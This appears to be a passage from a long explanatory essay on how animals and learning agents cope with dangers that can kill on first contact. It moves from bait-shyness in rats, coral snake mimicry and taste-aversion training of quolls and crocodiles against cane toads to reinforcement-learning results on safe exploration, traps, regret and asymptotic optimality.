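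They then designed an experiment to exclude these effects. Each rat had a single session with either a light or a taste, followed by lithium, a shock or a harmless injection of salt water. The next day, the rats that had been shocked got lithium and those that had been ill got a shock, so that both groups had experienced illness and shock. On the sixth day, rats almost completely avoided the taste that had come before illness and the light that had come before shock. They showed no sign of having learned the other two pairings. This is convincing evidence that the bias is real and that rats can learn from one bad experience.

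Rats can also connect a taste with an illness that starts hours later. Domjan reports that nobody has found learning across delays of four to six hours in any other situation. A bias towards blaming food makes such delays manageable, because a rat usually has fewer recent tastes to consider than sights and sounds. Ashby's strict trial and error includes neither the delayed learning nor the bias, because the homeostat drops whatever setting is in force when the trouble starts.

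A rat that survives a poisoned bait learns to avoid the food's taste rather than the poison itself. According to *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse*, Rzóska found in early work on bait-shyness that rats which refused a poisoned bait would readily eat the same poison in a new base. *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat* gives further evidence, from rats that received the poison through a tube, that bait-shy rats recognise the food that carried the poison. A survivor is therefore safe from that bait, but a pest controller can switch to another.

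### Poisons that act late

If a rat eats r grams of bait a day and first feels ill after t days, it has eaten rt grams by then. Suppose 20 grams are fatal and the rat eats 15 grams a day. If the poison acts in an hour, the rat has eaten well under a gram when it first feels ill. If the poison takes three days, the rat has eaten 45 grams, which is a fatal dose even if the rat identifies the cause at once.

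A delay also makes the cause harder to identify, because the rat has eaten other meals in the meantime. Researchers can study this effect on its own in animals that survive a limited dose. In *Learned bait-shyness by possums*, Morgan, Milne and O'Connor (2002) gave captive brushtail possums in New Zealand limited amounts of four poisons, let the survivors recover and offered them the same bait again. The poisons included sodium fluoroacetate, known by the trade name 1080, and brodifacoum, an anticoagulant, which stops blood from clotting.

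| Poison | Time before it takes effect | Survivors that refused the bait |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | 5 minutes | 79% |
| 1080 | 1 hour | 62% |
| Cholecalciferol (vitamin D3) | More than 24 hours | 20% |
| Brodifacoum | 1 to 4 weeks | 0% |

The pattern matches the argument's prediction, but the last figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 possums, the survivors of 22 that ate brodifacoum (41 per cent died). When none of 13 animals shows a behaviour, the true rate could still be about 20 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. The possums also had 34 days to forget brodifacoum and only 7 to forget cyanide. That probably made little difference, because the shyness that fast poisons caused was very persistent. About a third of the survivors of 1080 still refused the bait after two years.

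The possums' memory was long-lasting and specific to the type of bait. When Morgan and colleagues changed only the flavour of the 1080 pellets, 11 of 14 bait-shy possums still refused them. But all 13 possums in another group ate the poison when it was offered on carrot with the new flavour.

Bait-shyness may explain why poisoning with 1080 in one New Zealand forest killed 75 per cent of the possums in the first year, 30 per cent in the next and none in the third. Inherited resistance to the poison is another possible explanation. *Reduced efficacy of baiting programs for invasive species*, a review of baiting programmes, identifies doses too small to kill as the main cause of both avoidance and tolerance.

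Armour and Barnett had tried dicoumarol, an early anticoagulant, because they hoped that a poison with slow, inconspicuous effects would not make rats shy. In their three main field tests, it cut the population by about 70 per cent or more within nine weeks. But the amount of bait the rats ate fell by more than the deaths seemed to explain, and it stopped falling, or even rose, when the researchers changed the bait's base. In the laboratory, two of 16 wild rats clearly turned against a food that had contained the poison, and four more did so after a few days.

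Armour and Barnett were surprised, and concluded that even a slow poison might cause some shyness. The evidence is suggestive at best, because wild rats also disliked the taste of dicoumarol, and the 16 rats had no comparison group that went through the same diet changes without the poison. If the effect is real, delay makes it harder, but not always impossible, for rats to connect the food with the illness.

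Later anticoagulants worked better. In *Efficacy of rodenticide baits with decreased concentrations of brodifacoum*, all the house mice tested died within ten days, and those that fed on one of the baits for a single day died after an average of 4.8 days. A mouse that feels well the morning after trying this bait may already have eaten a lethal dose.

Ashby's rule about the first dose is too narrow, because a slow poison can kill through many small meals, none of them fatal alone, and the animal's condition may worsen over several days. A poison does not have to act suddenly, as long as the animal eats a fatal dose before it gets any information it can use. This happens whether the poison kills very quickly or causes illness very slowly.

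A rat could in principle protect itself by tasting each new food once and waiting for any ill effects. With a poison that takes up to four weeks to act, testing ten foods one at a time would take 40 weeks. Wild rats do not do this, and Clapperton cites a study in which brown rats that encountered several new foods did not even sample them in a way that would have helped identify a toxic one.

Rat populations have adapted to anticoagulant poisons more successfully than individual rats have. People began using anticoagulants against rodents in 1948, and *Biomarkers Potency to Monitor Non-target Fauna Poisoning by Anticoagulant Rodenticides* dates the first description of a resistant population to the 1960s. The resistant rodents had inherited the ability to survive the bait rather than learned to avoid it, and this resistance spread as susceptible animals died.

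## How animals avoid dangers they cannot survive learning about

A rat can learn to avoid a fast-acting poison because it can survive a small dose, but a mouse seldom gets a similar chance to learn about owls. In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), the American psychologist Robert Bolles argued that prey can't learn to defend themselves by surviving one attack after another, so their defences must be largely inborn.

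### Bolles's argument

Bolles thought that animals in nature don't learn to flee predators by surviving repeated attacks. An owl doesn't hoot five seconds before it pounces, and a mouse won't survive enough attacks to learn from them. He was disputing an account that psychologists had given since at least 1929, in which a small animal is hurt by a predator but escapes, and after a few more attacks learns to run at the sound or smell that comes before them.

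Bolles argued that an animal that had to discover its defences by trial and error would usually die before it found one that worked, because a failed defence against a predator is often fatal. Since prey do survive, they must have a workable defence the first time they need it. He called these defences species-specific defence reactions. The main ones are freezing, fleeing and fighting, and he held that fear restricts an animal to them.

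It follows that an animal should quickly learn to avoid a danger only if the required action is one of its natural defences. Ashby's rat did learn to press a pedal, but the pedal stopped a shock that had already begun. Frightened rats don't naturally press levers, and according to the textbook *Ecological Learning Theory*, it is very difficult to teach rats to press one in time to prevent a shock.

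The argument is strong against slow learning, since an animal that needed ten attacks to learn would seldom survive them all. But an animal that can learn from one attack has a much better chance, and an animal that can learn by watching others doesn't have to be attacked at all.

### How much is inborn

Fanselow (2018), in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors*, accepts that defensive actions are inborn but disagrees with the common view that animals also recognise most of their predators by instinct. Instinctive recognition would require genes to encode a description of every predator in all its variations. He thinks evolution produced a less demanding solution, a form of learning so fast that it can work during the first encounter.

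The usual evidence for inborn recognition is that rats freeze the first time they meet a cat. Fanselow calls this reasoning the "myth of the first time", because the rat may have learned its fear a few seconds earlier. Rats also freeze after their first electric shock if they have had time to look around the box, but not if the shock comes the moment they enter, apparently because they haven't had a chance to connect the box with the shock. Rats that enter a chamber at the same moment as a cat don't freeze either.

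Fanselow also cites Kim, who built a motorised Lego robot that surged at rats while they looked for food. The rats defended themselves the first time, although none of their ancestors can have met one. This is weaker evidence than it looks. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) describes nerve cells, found across the animal kingdom, that respond to a dark shape growing larger. Such shapes set off defensive responses without any earlier experience, even in human infants. A rat with cells like these would flee from a robot without learning anything about robots.

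For some species, the evidence for inborn recognition is much better. *Parents know best* reports that the hearts of damselfish embryos sped up more in response to the smell of predatory fish than to the smell of a plant-eating fish. Both smells were new to the embryos, so neither learning nor a general wariness of new things can explain the difference. The embryos may have been reacting to a chemical that fish-eaters release after a meal, which would let them recognise many predators by one sign. *Predator metamorphosis and its consequence for prey risk assessment* suggests that inborn recognition evolves mainly where the same predators stay around for a long time.

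Experience then refines what the animal inherits. Mice tend to run from a dark disc that expands overhead, as a diving hawk would, and to freeze when a small dot drifts across, as a cruising hawk would. *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice exposed to visual threats* reports that mice freeze more often when there is no refuge and soon stop reacting to a disc that never harms them. Vale, Evans and Branco (2017), in *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice*, found that the escape depends on what the mouse has quickly learned about its surroundings, such as the location of its shelter, which it can learn without first surviving an attack.

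Bolles was right that prey can't learn their defences from repeated attacks, but he underestimated how much animals can learn quickly or safely. His argument is strongest for a danger that kills nearly every animal that touches it.

### The coral snake puzzle

Coral snakes are small American snakes with bright rings, usually red, yellow and black. Their venom can kill a small bird or mammal in minutes. Several less venomous or harmless snakes in the same regions have similar rings. A predator killed by a coral snake's bite can't learn to avoid the rings, so a fatal bite doesn't fit the usual explanation of warning colours. In that explanation, a predator attacks an animal with such colours, suffers for it and avoids the pattern afterwards, which also protects harmless look-alikes.

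The zoologist Wolfgang Wickler proposed that predators learn from mildly venomous snakes that have the same rings as deadly coral snakes. The milder snakes hurt an attacker without killing it, and the attacker then avoids every snake with those rings. On this account, the deadly coral snake is the mimic and the milder snake is the model. Wickler called this Mertensian mimicry, after the herpetologist Robert Mertens.

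The idea depends on how common the milder snakes are. Suppose that a predator attacks ringed snakes at random until it either learns to avoid them or is killed. The calculation is the same as for a search that can end in death. If there are nine mild snakes for every deadly one, 90 per cent of predators learn in time. If the numbers are equal, only half do, and if there are no mild snakes, none do.

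Susan Smith, a biologist at the University of Costa Rica, tested whether turquoise-browed motmots avoid the coral snake's pattern without learning to (*Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator*, 1975). These birds eat lizards and probably small snakes. Smith took nine chicks from four broods out of their nests when they were between 6 and 20 days old. Motmots nest in burrows, so the chicks had had no chance to see a coral snake. She raised them by hand until they could catch their own prey.

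She then put painted wooden rods, about 8 centimetres long and 1 centimetre thick, on the floor of each brood's cage and counted pecks for five minutes. Some rods had the pattern all over. Others had it only on one end, so a bird could peck at the rod while avoiding the paint.

| Pattern | Pecks at fully painted rods | Share of pecks at the painted end of part-painted rods |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow with red rings | 0 | 15% |
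| Yellow with red stripes along the rod | 60 | 47% |
| Green with blue rings | 89 | 67% |

The birds flew to the far corner of the cage when they saw the rod with yellow and red rings, and many gave alarm calls. They did not show this fear of a rod with yellow and red stripes in the same proportions, or of one with green and blue rings, so neither the colours nor the rings alone explain it. When only one end of a rod had yellow and red rings, the birds aimed 80 per cent of their pecks at the other end.

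Each brood shared a cage, so one frightened bird could have alarmed the others, and the experiment is closer to four independent tests than to nine. The difference between no pecks and 60 or 89 is still large. Smith also pointed out that the area where she found the chicks apparently had no mildly poisonous snake with this pattern, so Wickler's explanation couldn't work there. In 1977 she reported that inexperienced great kiskadees, a large flycatcher species, recognised the coral snake pattern too.

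Not all predators seem to have the aversion, since Smith cites reports of other birds that caught coral snakes or their harmless mimics. Some of these attackers lived, which suggests another solution to the puzzle. A predator might get a weak bite, recover and avoid the pattern from then on. But a bird that kills the snake without being hurt learns that ringed snakes are good to eat. This explanation therefore works only if a fair number of bites are painful but not fatal, and Smith thought that either of the local venomous species could probably kill a motmot.

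UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) reports a field study by David and Karin Pfennig and their colleagues, who found that the look-alikes lose their protection in places without coral snakes. They had predicted this because nothing there would remove the predators that ignored the pattern. Karin Pfennig thought that predators probably don't learn from coral snakes, because a single bite puts them "out of the gene pool". But the geographical pattern doesn't show that the aversion is inborn, since predators that learned from survivable bites would also avoid ringed snakes only where some of those snakes could hurt them. Smith's motmots are better evidence for an inborn aversion, at least in one species.

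### Learning by deaths

Motmots can evolve to avoid coral snakes without any bird learning from a fatal encounter. Suppose a few birds inherit a dislike of the snakes' red and yellow rings. Coral snakes kill some of the other birds, so the cautious ones leave a larger share of the next generation. After enough generations, nearly every bird has the dislike, although no individual has changed its behaviour.

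Inherited avoidance of a lethal danger comes from trial and error by a lineage. Each inherited way of behaving is a trial, and death eliminates the ones that fail. No individual has to sense the danger coming or survive a fatal trial, because the information is preserved in the animals that remain. The relay and spring that defeat a single homeostat would not necessarily defeat a population of homeostats that could breed.

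In a simple model of how fast the aversion spreads, offspring inherit it unchanged from one parent, it has no drawbacks, and snakes kill a fraction m of the birds without it in each generation before they breed. The ratio of averse birds to the others then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m) per generation. If one bird in 1,000 has the aversion at the start, half of them will have it after about 690 generations when m is 1 per cent, or about ten when m is 50 per cent.

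Selection is therefore fast only when many animals die, and a population that loses half its members in every generation may not last ten generations. The useful variant also has to exist already or appear in time. If each animal has a one in 1,000 chance of carrying it, a population of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no carriers. A danger that kills every animal without the variant would then wipe out the population.

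The protection can also fade once the danger has gone, because a lineage, like a homeostat, doesn't store the reason for a behaviour. Conservationists moved northern quolls, which are cat-sized Australian marsupials, to islands without predators. After 13 generations, according to Island Conservation (2026), the island quolls no longer avoided the scent of their natural predators, while mainland quolls still did.

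New dangers are the hardest case, because selection can only have prepared a lineage for what its ancestors met.

### The cane toad

In 1935, people brought the cane toad to Queensland to control pests, but it failed to do so and spread across northern Australia. When threatened, the toad releases a poison that acts on the heart. Quolls eat frogs, and they treat the toad as a large frog. Like most Australian predators, they did not evolve alongside toads of this kind, and they die within minutes of trying to eat an adult.

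Quoll numbers crashed in Kakadu National Park soon after the toads arrived, and several populations there disappeared. Some populations of freshwater crocodiles fell by 65 to 77 per cent. Others showed no early decline, especially where crocodiles seldom hunt on land.

Some predators adapted to toxic invasive toads. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports tests on monitor lizards, which eat a wide range of prey. In areas without toads, about 40 per cent refused a toad's leg even though they readily ate other food. Soon after toads arrive in an area, almost all the surviving monitors refuse toad legs, and monitors there still do 80 years later. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles at sites without toads took 290 chicken baits and 262 toad baits, while those at a site with toads took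 19 chicken baits and 5 toad baits.

Natural selection would produce both patterns if the toad-eaters died and the fussy animals survived, but so would learning if some animals got sick and recovered. We therefore can't work out how many animals learned to refuse toads by counting those that refuse them after an invasion.

Predators can learn to avoid the toads because the dose of poison varies. Very small toads carry too little to kill, so an animal that meets one first may become ill and then avoid the rest. But the toads at the front of an invasion are mostly large, so several research teams have tried to teach predators by feeding them toads that cause illness but not death. Mildly poisonous snakes have the same effect on predators in Wickler's theory.

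### Training quolls

*Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator* (O'Donnell, Webb and Shine, 2010) reports an experiment on 62 young quolls bred in captivity. The researchers gave 31 of them a dead toad weighing under 2 grams, dosed with thiabendazole, a drug that causes nausea. The other 31 got nothing. A day or two later, the researchers filmed 19 of the trained quolls and 15 of the untrained ones with a small live toad. One trained quoll bit the toad and let go at once, and the rest left it alone. Four untrained quolls attacked, though a mesh kept them from eating it.

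The team then fitted the quolls with radio collars and released them at five sites with toads. Within hours, the team saw four untrained quolls attack large toads, go into convulsions and die. In all, toads killed at least five of the 17 untrained males and two of the 14 trained males that the team followed. The team could not attribute any female's death to a toad.

Those counts are too small to prove much. Stronger evidence comes from a statistical model of all the tracking data, which estimated the chance that a quoll present one day would still be alive and in the area the next. For males, this daily chance was 0.88 with training and 0.58 without; for females, it was 0.94 and 0.84. Over a week, that comes to 41 per cent with training and 2 per cent without for males, and 65 and 30 per cent for females. True survival was higher, because quolls that left the area count as lost, but trained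 and untrained animals would have to leave at very different rates to produce a gap this large.

Two trained males still died. O'Donnell and colleagues suggest that the males' aversion to the tiny, dead toads used in training may not have carried over to the big, moving toads in the wild.

*Out of the frying pan* (Jolly 2018) describes a later release of 29 quolls from a predator-free island into Kakadu. Researchers had trained 22 of them to avoid toads. Toads killed almost all of the seven untrained quolls within three days. The trained ones lived longer, and some mated. But they had lost their fear of dingoes, which killed many of them despite some basic predator training. The Australian Department of Agriculture counted three trained quolls still alive at the site after three weeks. When it released nine more trained quolls the next year, two females survived.

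Training captive animals one by one doesn't help the wild population, so conservationists next tried bait. Indigo, Smith and colleagues (*Not such silly sausages*, 2018) found signs that quolls avoided toads after eating sausages made of toad meat and the nausea drug. Between 2015 and 2017, conservationists put out these baits for three wild populations before the toads arrived and left four others without bait for comparison.

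*Can conditioned taste aversion be deployed at a landscape level* (Indigo, 2023) reports that quoll numbers fell more at sites with baits (94 per cent) than at sites without them (65 per cent).

Indigo offers several explanations. Most quolls had lost their aversion within 120 days, individuals differed in how they responded, and the dose may have been too low. Fading or a low dose would explain why the baits didn't help, but not why the baited populations did worse. The researchers had not assigned sites at random, so the baited sites may have been in more danger from the start. The trial does not support baiting wild quolls in this way.

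Inherited aversion may also explain some of the earlier successes. Indigo suggests that some quolls that seemed to remember their training for a long time may have been born with an aversion to toads. *Avoiding the last supper* (2017) found that a lineage founded by trained quolls had survived in Kakadu for several generations. The descendants might have learned from small toads, but they might also have inherited the caution that kept their ancestors alive. The Australian Wildlife Conservancy now thinks some populations may survive a toad invasion without help, for either reason.

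### Training crocodiles

The results for crocodiles are more encouraging. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes fieldwork with the Bunuba Rangers, an Indigenous ranger group, in the gorges of north-western Australia. The team removed the poisonous parts from adult toads, injected the carcasses with lithium chloride to cause nausea, and hung 2,395 of them just above the water. Each round of baiting lasted five nights.

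Crocodiles took 92 per cent of the toad baits on the first night and 51 per cent on the last. To check whether the crocodiles were just full, the team hung chicken next to the toads on those two nights. In one isolated group of pools, the share of toads taken fell from 96 per cent on the first night to 26 per cent on the fifth, while the share of chicken taken fell from 92 to 76 per cent. This is good evidence of an aversion to the toad baits in particular.

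It is harder to say whether the baiting saved lives. The best records come from the Danggu gorge, where toads arrived in 2019 and the team put out baits late in the 2021 dry season. The team put out no baits at Roundwater, a small group of pools 5 kilometres downstream.

| Year | Dead crocodiles at Danggu | Dead crocodiles at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33% of the population) | No count |
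| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12 (about 6%), 3 of them after baiting | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues report that deaths fell by 95 per cent after baiting, but they compare 63 deaths in a whole season with three in the last part of another. Nine crocodiles had died in 2021 by the end of the baiting, so deaths were probably well down before the baits could have their full effect. Between the whole of 2020 and the whole of 2022, deaths fell by about two thirds, which is still substantial given that the rate at Roundwater stayed high.

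The fall may have another cause. Toads had killed about 30 per cent of the Danggu crocodiles in each of two successive years, presumably those most inclined to eat toads, so the survivors may have been safer even without training. Roundwater's crocodiles kept dying for three years, which counts against this explanation. But Roundwater was a single site with only about 20 or 30 animals, and the team couldn't follow individual crocodiles at any site.

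At the other baited sites, toads had only just arrived. The team found eight dead crocodiles there before baiting ended in 2021 and none afterwards. When the team baited one of these sites again a year later, crocodiles took many baits at first but stopped sooner than before, which suggests that they had partly forgotten and needed a reminder. The researchers recommend several years of baiting.

A bait that sickens animals without killing them can therefore turn a lethal discontinuity into a graded danger, and some animals do learn from it. But someone has to know about the danger in advance, make a nonlethal version that resembles it closely enough, and repeat the training before its effect wears off.

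### Learning from another animal's fear

An animal can also learn from what happens to others, which gives it some of the benefit of pooled experience. *Social learning about predators* (2004) reviews evidence of this in fish, birds and mammals.

Fanselow describes the psychologist Susan Mineka's research on fear of snakes in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys that had grown up in the wild were terrified of snakes, including toy ones. Monkeys born in the laboratory were not, but they quickly learned the fear when they saw an older monkey react to a snake, even on video.

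Mineka edited videos of frightened monkeys so that the same kind of reaction seemed to be a response to either a snake or a flower. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version learned little fear of flowers, so they were not simply learning to fear whatever frightened others. They had inherited a readiness to learn a fear of snakes, rather than the fear itself. This resembles the bias that makes rats blame illness on a taste, except that the monkeys learned without being hurt.

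Inborn and learned fears can't always be clearly separated. In a study by Masataka that Fanselow also cites, laboratory-born squirrel monkeys that had never seen a snake feared snakes if they had eaten live insects when young.

Fish can learn about a danger from another fish that did not survive it. When a predator injures a minnow or one of its relatives, the broken skin releases a chemical that frightens other fish of the same kind. Evans and colleagues explain that these fish associate the chemical with whatever they see or smell nearby, and so learn to fear a predator they have never met.

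An animal often needs only one such event to learn a fear, and *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* describes a problem this creates. The animal will learn to fear a harmless fish that happens to be swimming past as easily as it learns to fear the pike. Unless it also has ways to learn what is safe, it will learn many false fears and waste time and energy on them.

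Social learning also needs a witness. A quoll that eats a toad alone at night leaves the other quolls no wiser.

### Why false alarms are worth having

The reasoning that tells a feeding bird when to take off also gives a general rule for any uncertain danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of responding and H the harm that the response would prevent. Responding costs C every time. Not responding costs H with probability p, or pH on average. Responding is therefore better when pH is greater than C, that is, when

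p > C/H.

If a mouse loses five minutes' feeding each time it runs for cover, and being caught is as bad as losing 50,000 minutes, it should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 10,000. Near that threshold, it will run from nothing about 9,999 times for every time it runs from a predator. Someone watching it would think it too nervous. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, since people put up with alarms that go off for burnt toast because they want one that never misses a fire.

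H is the harm the mouse avoids by running, not the full harm it faces. If running saves the mouse only half the time, H is halved and the threshold doubles to 1 in 5,000. If nothing the mouse can do would help, H is zero and it does better to keep eating.

The strength of a sign matters too. Suppose a predator is nearby in one minute out of 100,000, and a certain rustle is ten times as likely when there is one. Hearing the rustle raises the probability to about 1 in 10,000, just enough to make running worthwhile. Where predators are ten times as rare, a sound would have to be about 100 times as likely when a predator is nearby to justify running. This is why Evans and colleagues expect animals to react to weaker signs where the risk is higher.

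A rule that treats each alarm separately can still starve the animal. A mouse that hears 300 rustles a day and loses five minutes to each would need 25 hours a day just to respond to them. In reality, C rises with hunger, because losing another meal harms a hungry animal more than a full one, and hungry crayfish do flee less often. Treating death as infinitely bad would also be a mistake, because the threshold would then be zero and the mouse would starve in its hole.

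Animals also respond to fewer false alarms by ignoring signs that have proved harmless, as mice do with the expanding disc. This is sensible, but it assumes that a sign that has been harmless so far will stay harmless, so it leaves them vulnerable in the same way as Russell's chicken.

When a danger is new, an animal can badly misjudge p, the chance that it is deadly. If a quoll's life is worth 3,000 meals and a large unfamiliar frog is worth one, the quoll should refuse any such frog with more than a 1 in 3,000 chance of being deadly. Before cane toads arrived, the experience of quolls and their ancestors suggested that the chance was close to zero, and a quoll that refused big frogs would have gone hungry needlessly. O'Donnell and colleagues found that male quolls bite large, unfamiliar frogs without sniffing them first, while females are more careful. The males' boldness presumably did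 them little harm before the toads came.

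## Proofs that a learner cannot explore everything and stay safe

A quoll that had eaten only harmless frogs had no way to know that its first cane toad would kill it, and neither would a far more intelligent animal with the same experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved general versions of this point that hold for any learner, however much it can remember or calculate.

Safe exploration means learning by trying actions while keeping irreversible failures absent or rare during learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines the aim a little more loosely, as avoiding exploratory actions with "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

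### Traps, ergodic environments and regret

Many of the proofs describe the learner's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and a probability for each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the past matters only if the state includes a record of it. The learner doesn't know the probabilities when it starts.

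Regret measures how much reward the learner loses through this ignorance. It is the expected total reward of the best policy for the environment over m steps, minus the learner's expected total. If the best policy averages 1 per step and the learner averages 0.9, the learner's regret after 1,000 steps is 100. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret grows more slowly than m, so that its average loss per step shrinks to zero. A regret of √m, for example, is 1,000 after a million steps, or 0.001 per step.

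*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap, which in learning theory means a state or set of states from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. The agent gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state, the trap, and gets 0 forever, whatever it does or learns afterwards. An agent that takes b at step 100 has lost 99.99 per cent of the available reward by step 1,000,000.

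An ergodic environment has no traps, because the learner can get from every state to every other, so it can undo every mistake. (Some writers use the word more strictly, for environments where the learner keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows.)

Classical guarantees depend on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. Suppose a learner usually takes the action that looks best, but at step t it explores with probability 1/t by picking one of two actions at random. In a million steps it explores about 14 times. If it loses 10 units of reward each time it picks the wrong action and then recovers, it loses about 72 units in total. In Kosoy's environment, where the wrong action is fatal, the same amount of exploration gives the learner about a 1 in 1,800 chance of avoiding the trap for a million steps. That chance keeps falling towards zero as the learner continues,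 because the exploration probabilities (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on) add up to infinity. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of random exploration eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Even in an ergodic environment, recovery can take too long to be useful. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on learning in very general environments, a learner's worst-case expected regret grows at least like √(SAdm). Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, m is the number of steps the learner runs for, and d is the diameter, roughly the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. The regret is small compared with m only when m is much larger than S × A × d. With 10 states, 4 actions and one state that takes a million steps to leave, m must be much larger than 40 million. For a learner that runs for fewer steps, the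 slow state is as bad as a trap.

Other guarantees depend on the experimenter returning the learner to the start after each attempt, or compare the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that a learner can recover from any error. That assumption is reasonable for a program that can lose a million video games and start again, but not for a surgical robot, unless the robot can learn everything it needs in a realistic enough simulation.

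### Two doors

Suppose a learner faces two closed doors and must open one. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to death, which counts as 0 forever. The left door kills in world L, and the right door kills in world R. The two worlds look the same until the learner opens a door. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* takes this example from a 2005 book by Marcus Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues call it the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

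Let q be the probability that the learner opens the left door. The learner can choose by any rule, including tossing a coin, but it has the same information in both worlds, so q is the same in both. It dies with probability q in world L and 1 − q in world R. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

The proof is short, and even a cleverer learner couldn't get round it, because the learner has no evidence to reason from. The spring at 30 degrees posed the same difficulty, since the magnets moved in exactly the same way whether or not anyone had connected the relay.

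If the learner faces k of these choices in a row, and the deadly door can be on either side each time, there are 2^k possible worlds. If someone picks a world by tossing a fair coin for each choice, the learner can't use the earlier doors to predict the next one, so it survives each choice with probability 1/2 and all k with probability 2^−k. This is its average over all the worlds, so in at least one world its chance of survival must be 2^−k or lower. With ten choices, that is 1 in 1,024. A learner that tosses its own fair coin at every choice has exactly this chance in every world, so no rule has a better worst case than tossing a coin.

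The result depends on the choices being unrelated. If the same side is deadly every time, there are only two possible worlds, and a learner that survives the first choice can keep choosing the same side. Its worst-case chance of survival is then 1/2, however many choices follow.

A group can do much better than an individual even when the choices are unrelated. At each choice, one member tries the left door while the others watch, then they follow if it survives or go right if it dies. At most one member dies per choice, so a group of eleven gets at least one member through all ten choices in every one of the 1,024 worlds.

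### The option of waiting

In real life there is often a third choice, which is to leave both doors shut. Suppose waiting is harmless and pays 0.2 a step. The regret after 1,000 steps is then:

| Rule | If the left door kills | If the right door kills |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1,000 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1,000 |
| Toss a coin | 500 | 500 |
| Wait forever | 800 | 800 |

The learner can now guarantee its survival, but only by never opening a door and so giving up the larger reward. Waiting before choosing doesn't help, because it gives the learner no information about the doors. If waiting gives a reward of w per step, the best worst-case regret over m steps is the smaller of m/2 and (1 − w)m. Both grow in proportion to m, so no learner can guarantee that its average regret per step will shrink.

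By this measure, tossing a coin is better than waiting whenever w is below 1/2, even though one door kills. This is because the measure treats death as no worse than earning nothing. If death counts as −9 a step instead of 0, the regret from tossing a coin rises to 5,000, while the regret from waiting is still 800. A designer who thinks that death is much worse than a missed opportunity has to include that in the rewards. Waiting can also be harmful, as it is for an autopilot in a falling plane.

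The same problem comes up in online search, where an agent looks for a goal without a map. A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as the bottom of a cliff. *Online Search Agents*, a set of student notes from Yousef's Notes, gives the standard result that no algorithm can always avoid dead ends. In the proof, an adversary builds the maze while the agent explores it, and puts the dead end behind whichever of two doors the agent opens. This works directly for an agent that follows a fixed rule, and an agent that chooses at random still fails at least half the time in one of the two possible mazes.

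In the notes, a space is "safely explorable" if some goal is reachable from every state the agent can get to. This condition is weaker than ergodicity because the agent doesn't have to be able to return to earlier states. For example, a town of one-way streets is safely explorable if a driver can still reach the station after any series of turns.

Even an agent that knows all the rules of its environment can't always identify dead ends quickly. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), which cites Russell and Norvig's textbook when discussing dead ends, points out that identifying them is NP-complete in many environments, so no known method is fast in every case. More computing power can push back this limit on calculation, but it doesn't help the learner at the two doors.

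### Doing as well as possible from here

No learner can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as was possible from the beginning, so theorists have also studied a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) requires only that a learner eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

Let h be the learner's history so far. The value V(h) is a weighted average of the learner's expected future rewards, with less weight on later ones. If every reward is between 0 and 1, so is the value. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy could have after h. A learner is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the gap V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability 1 as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of the gap over time has to go to zero.

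Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and a learner pulls the bad lever only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. That is 20 bad pulls in the first million steps, and the average gap shrinks to zero, so the learner meets the weak version. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the gap is at least 0.1 at every bad pull. The learner fails the strong version because the bad pulls never stop, which keeps the gap from settling at zero.

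Under both definitions, a learner stuck in a trap is acting optimally. V* is the best value possible after what has already happened, so once a learner is in a trap that gives 0 reward forever, V* and the learner's own value are both 0, which leaves no gap between them. At the two doors, either choice therefore passes the test. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out, and thought it seemed unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments. *AIXIjs* (2017) advises taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" for the same reason.

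The standard is much harder to meet for a learner that stays out of traps. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy with fixed rules can be strongly optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate. In one environment, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal learner must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever, and a learner that has stopped making such runs will never find it.

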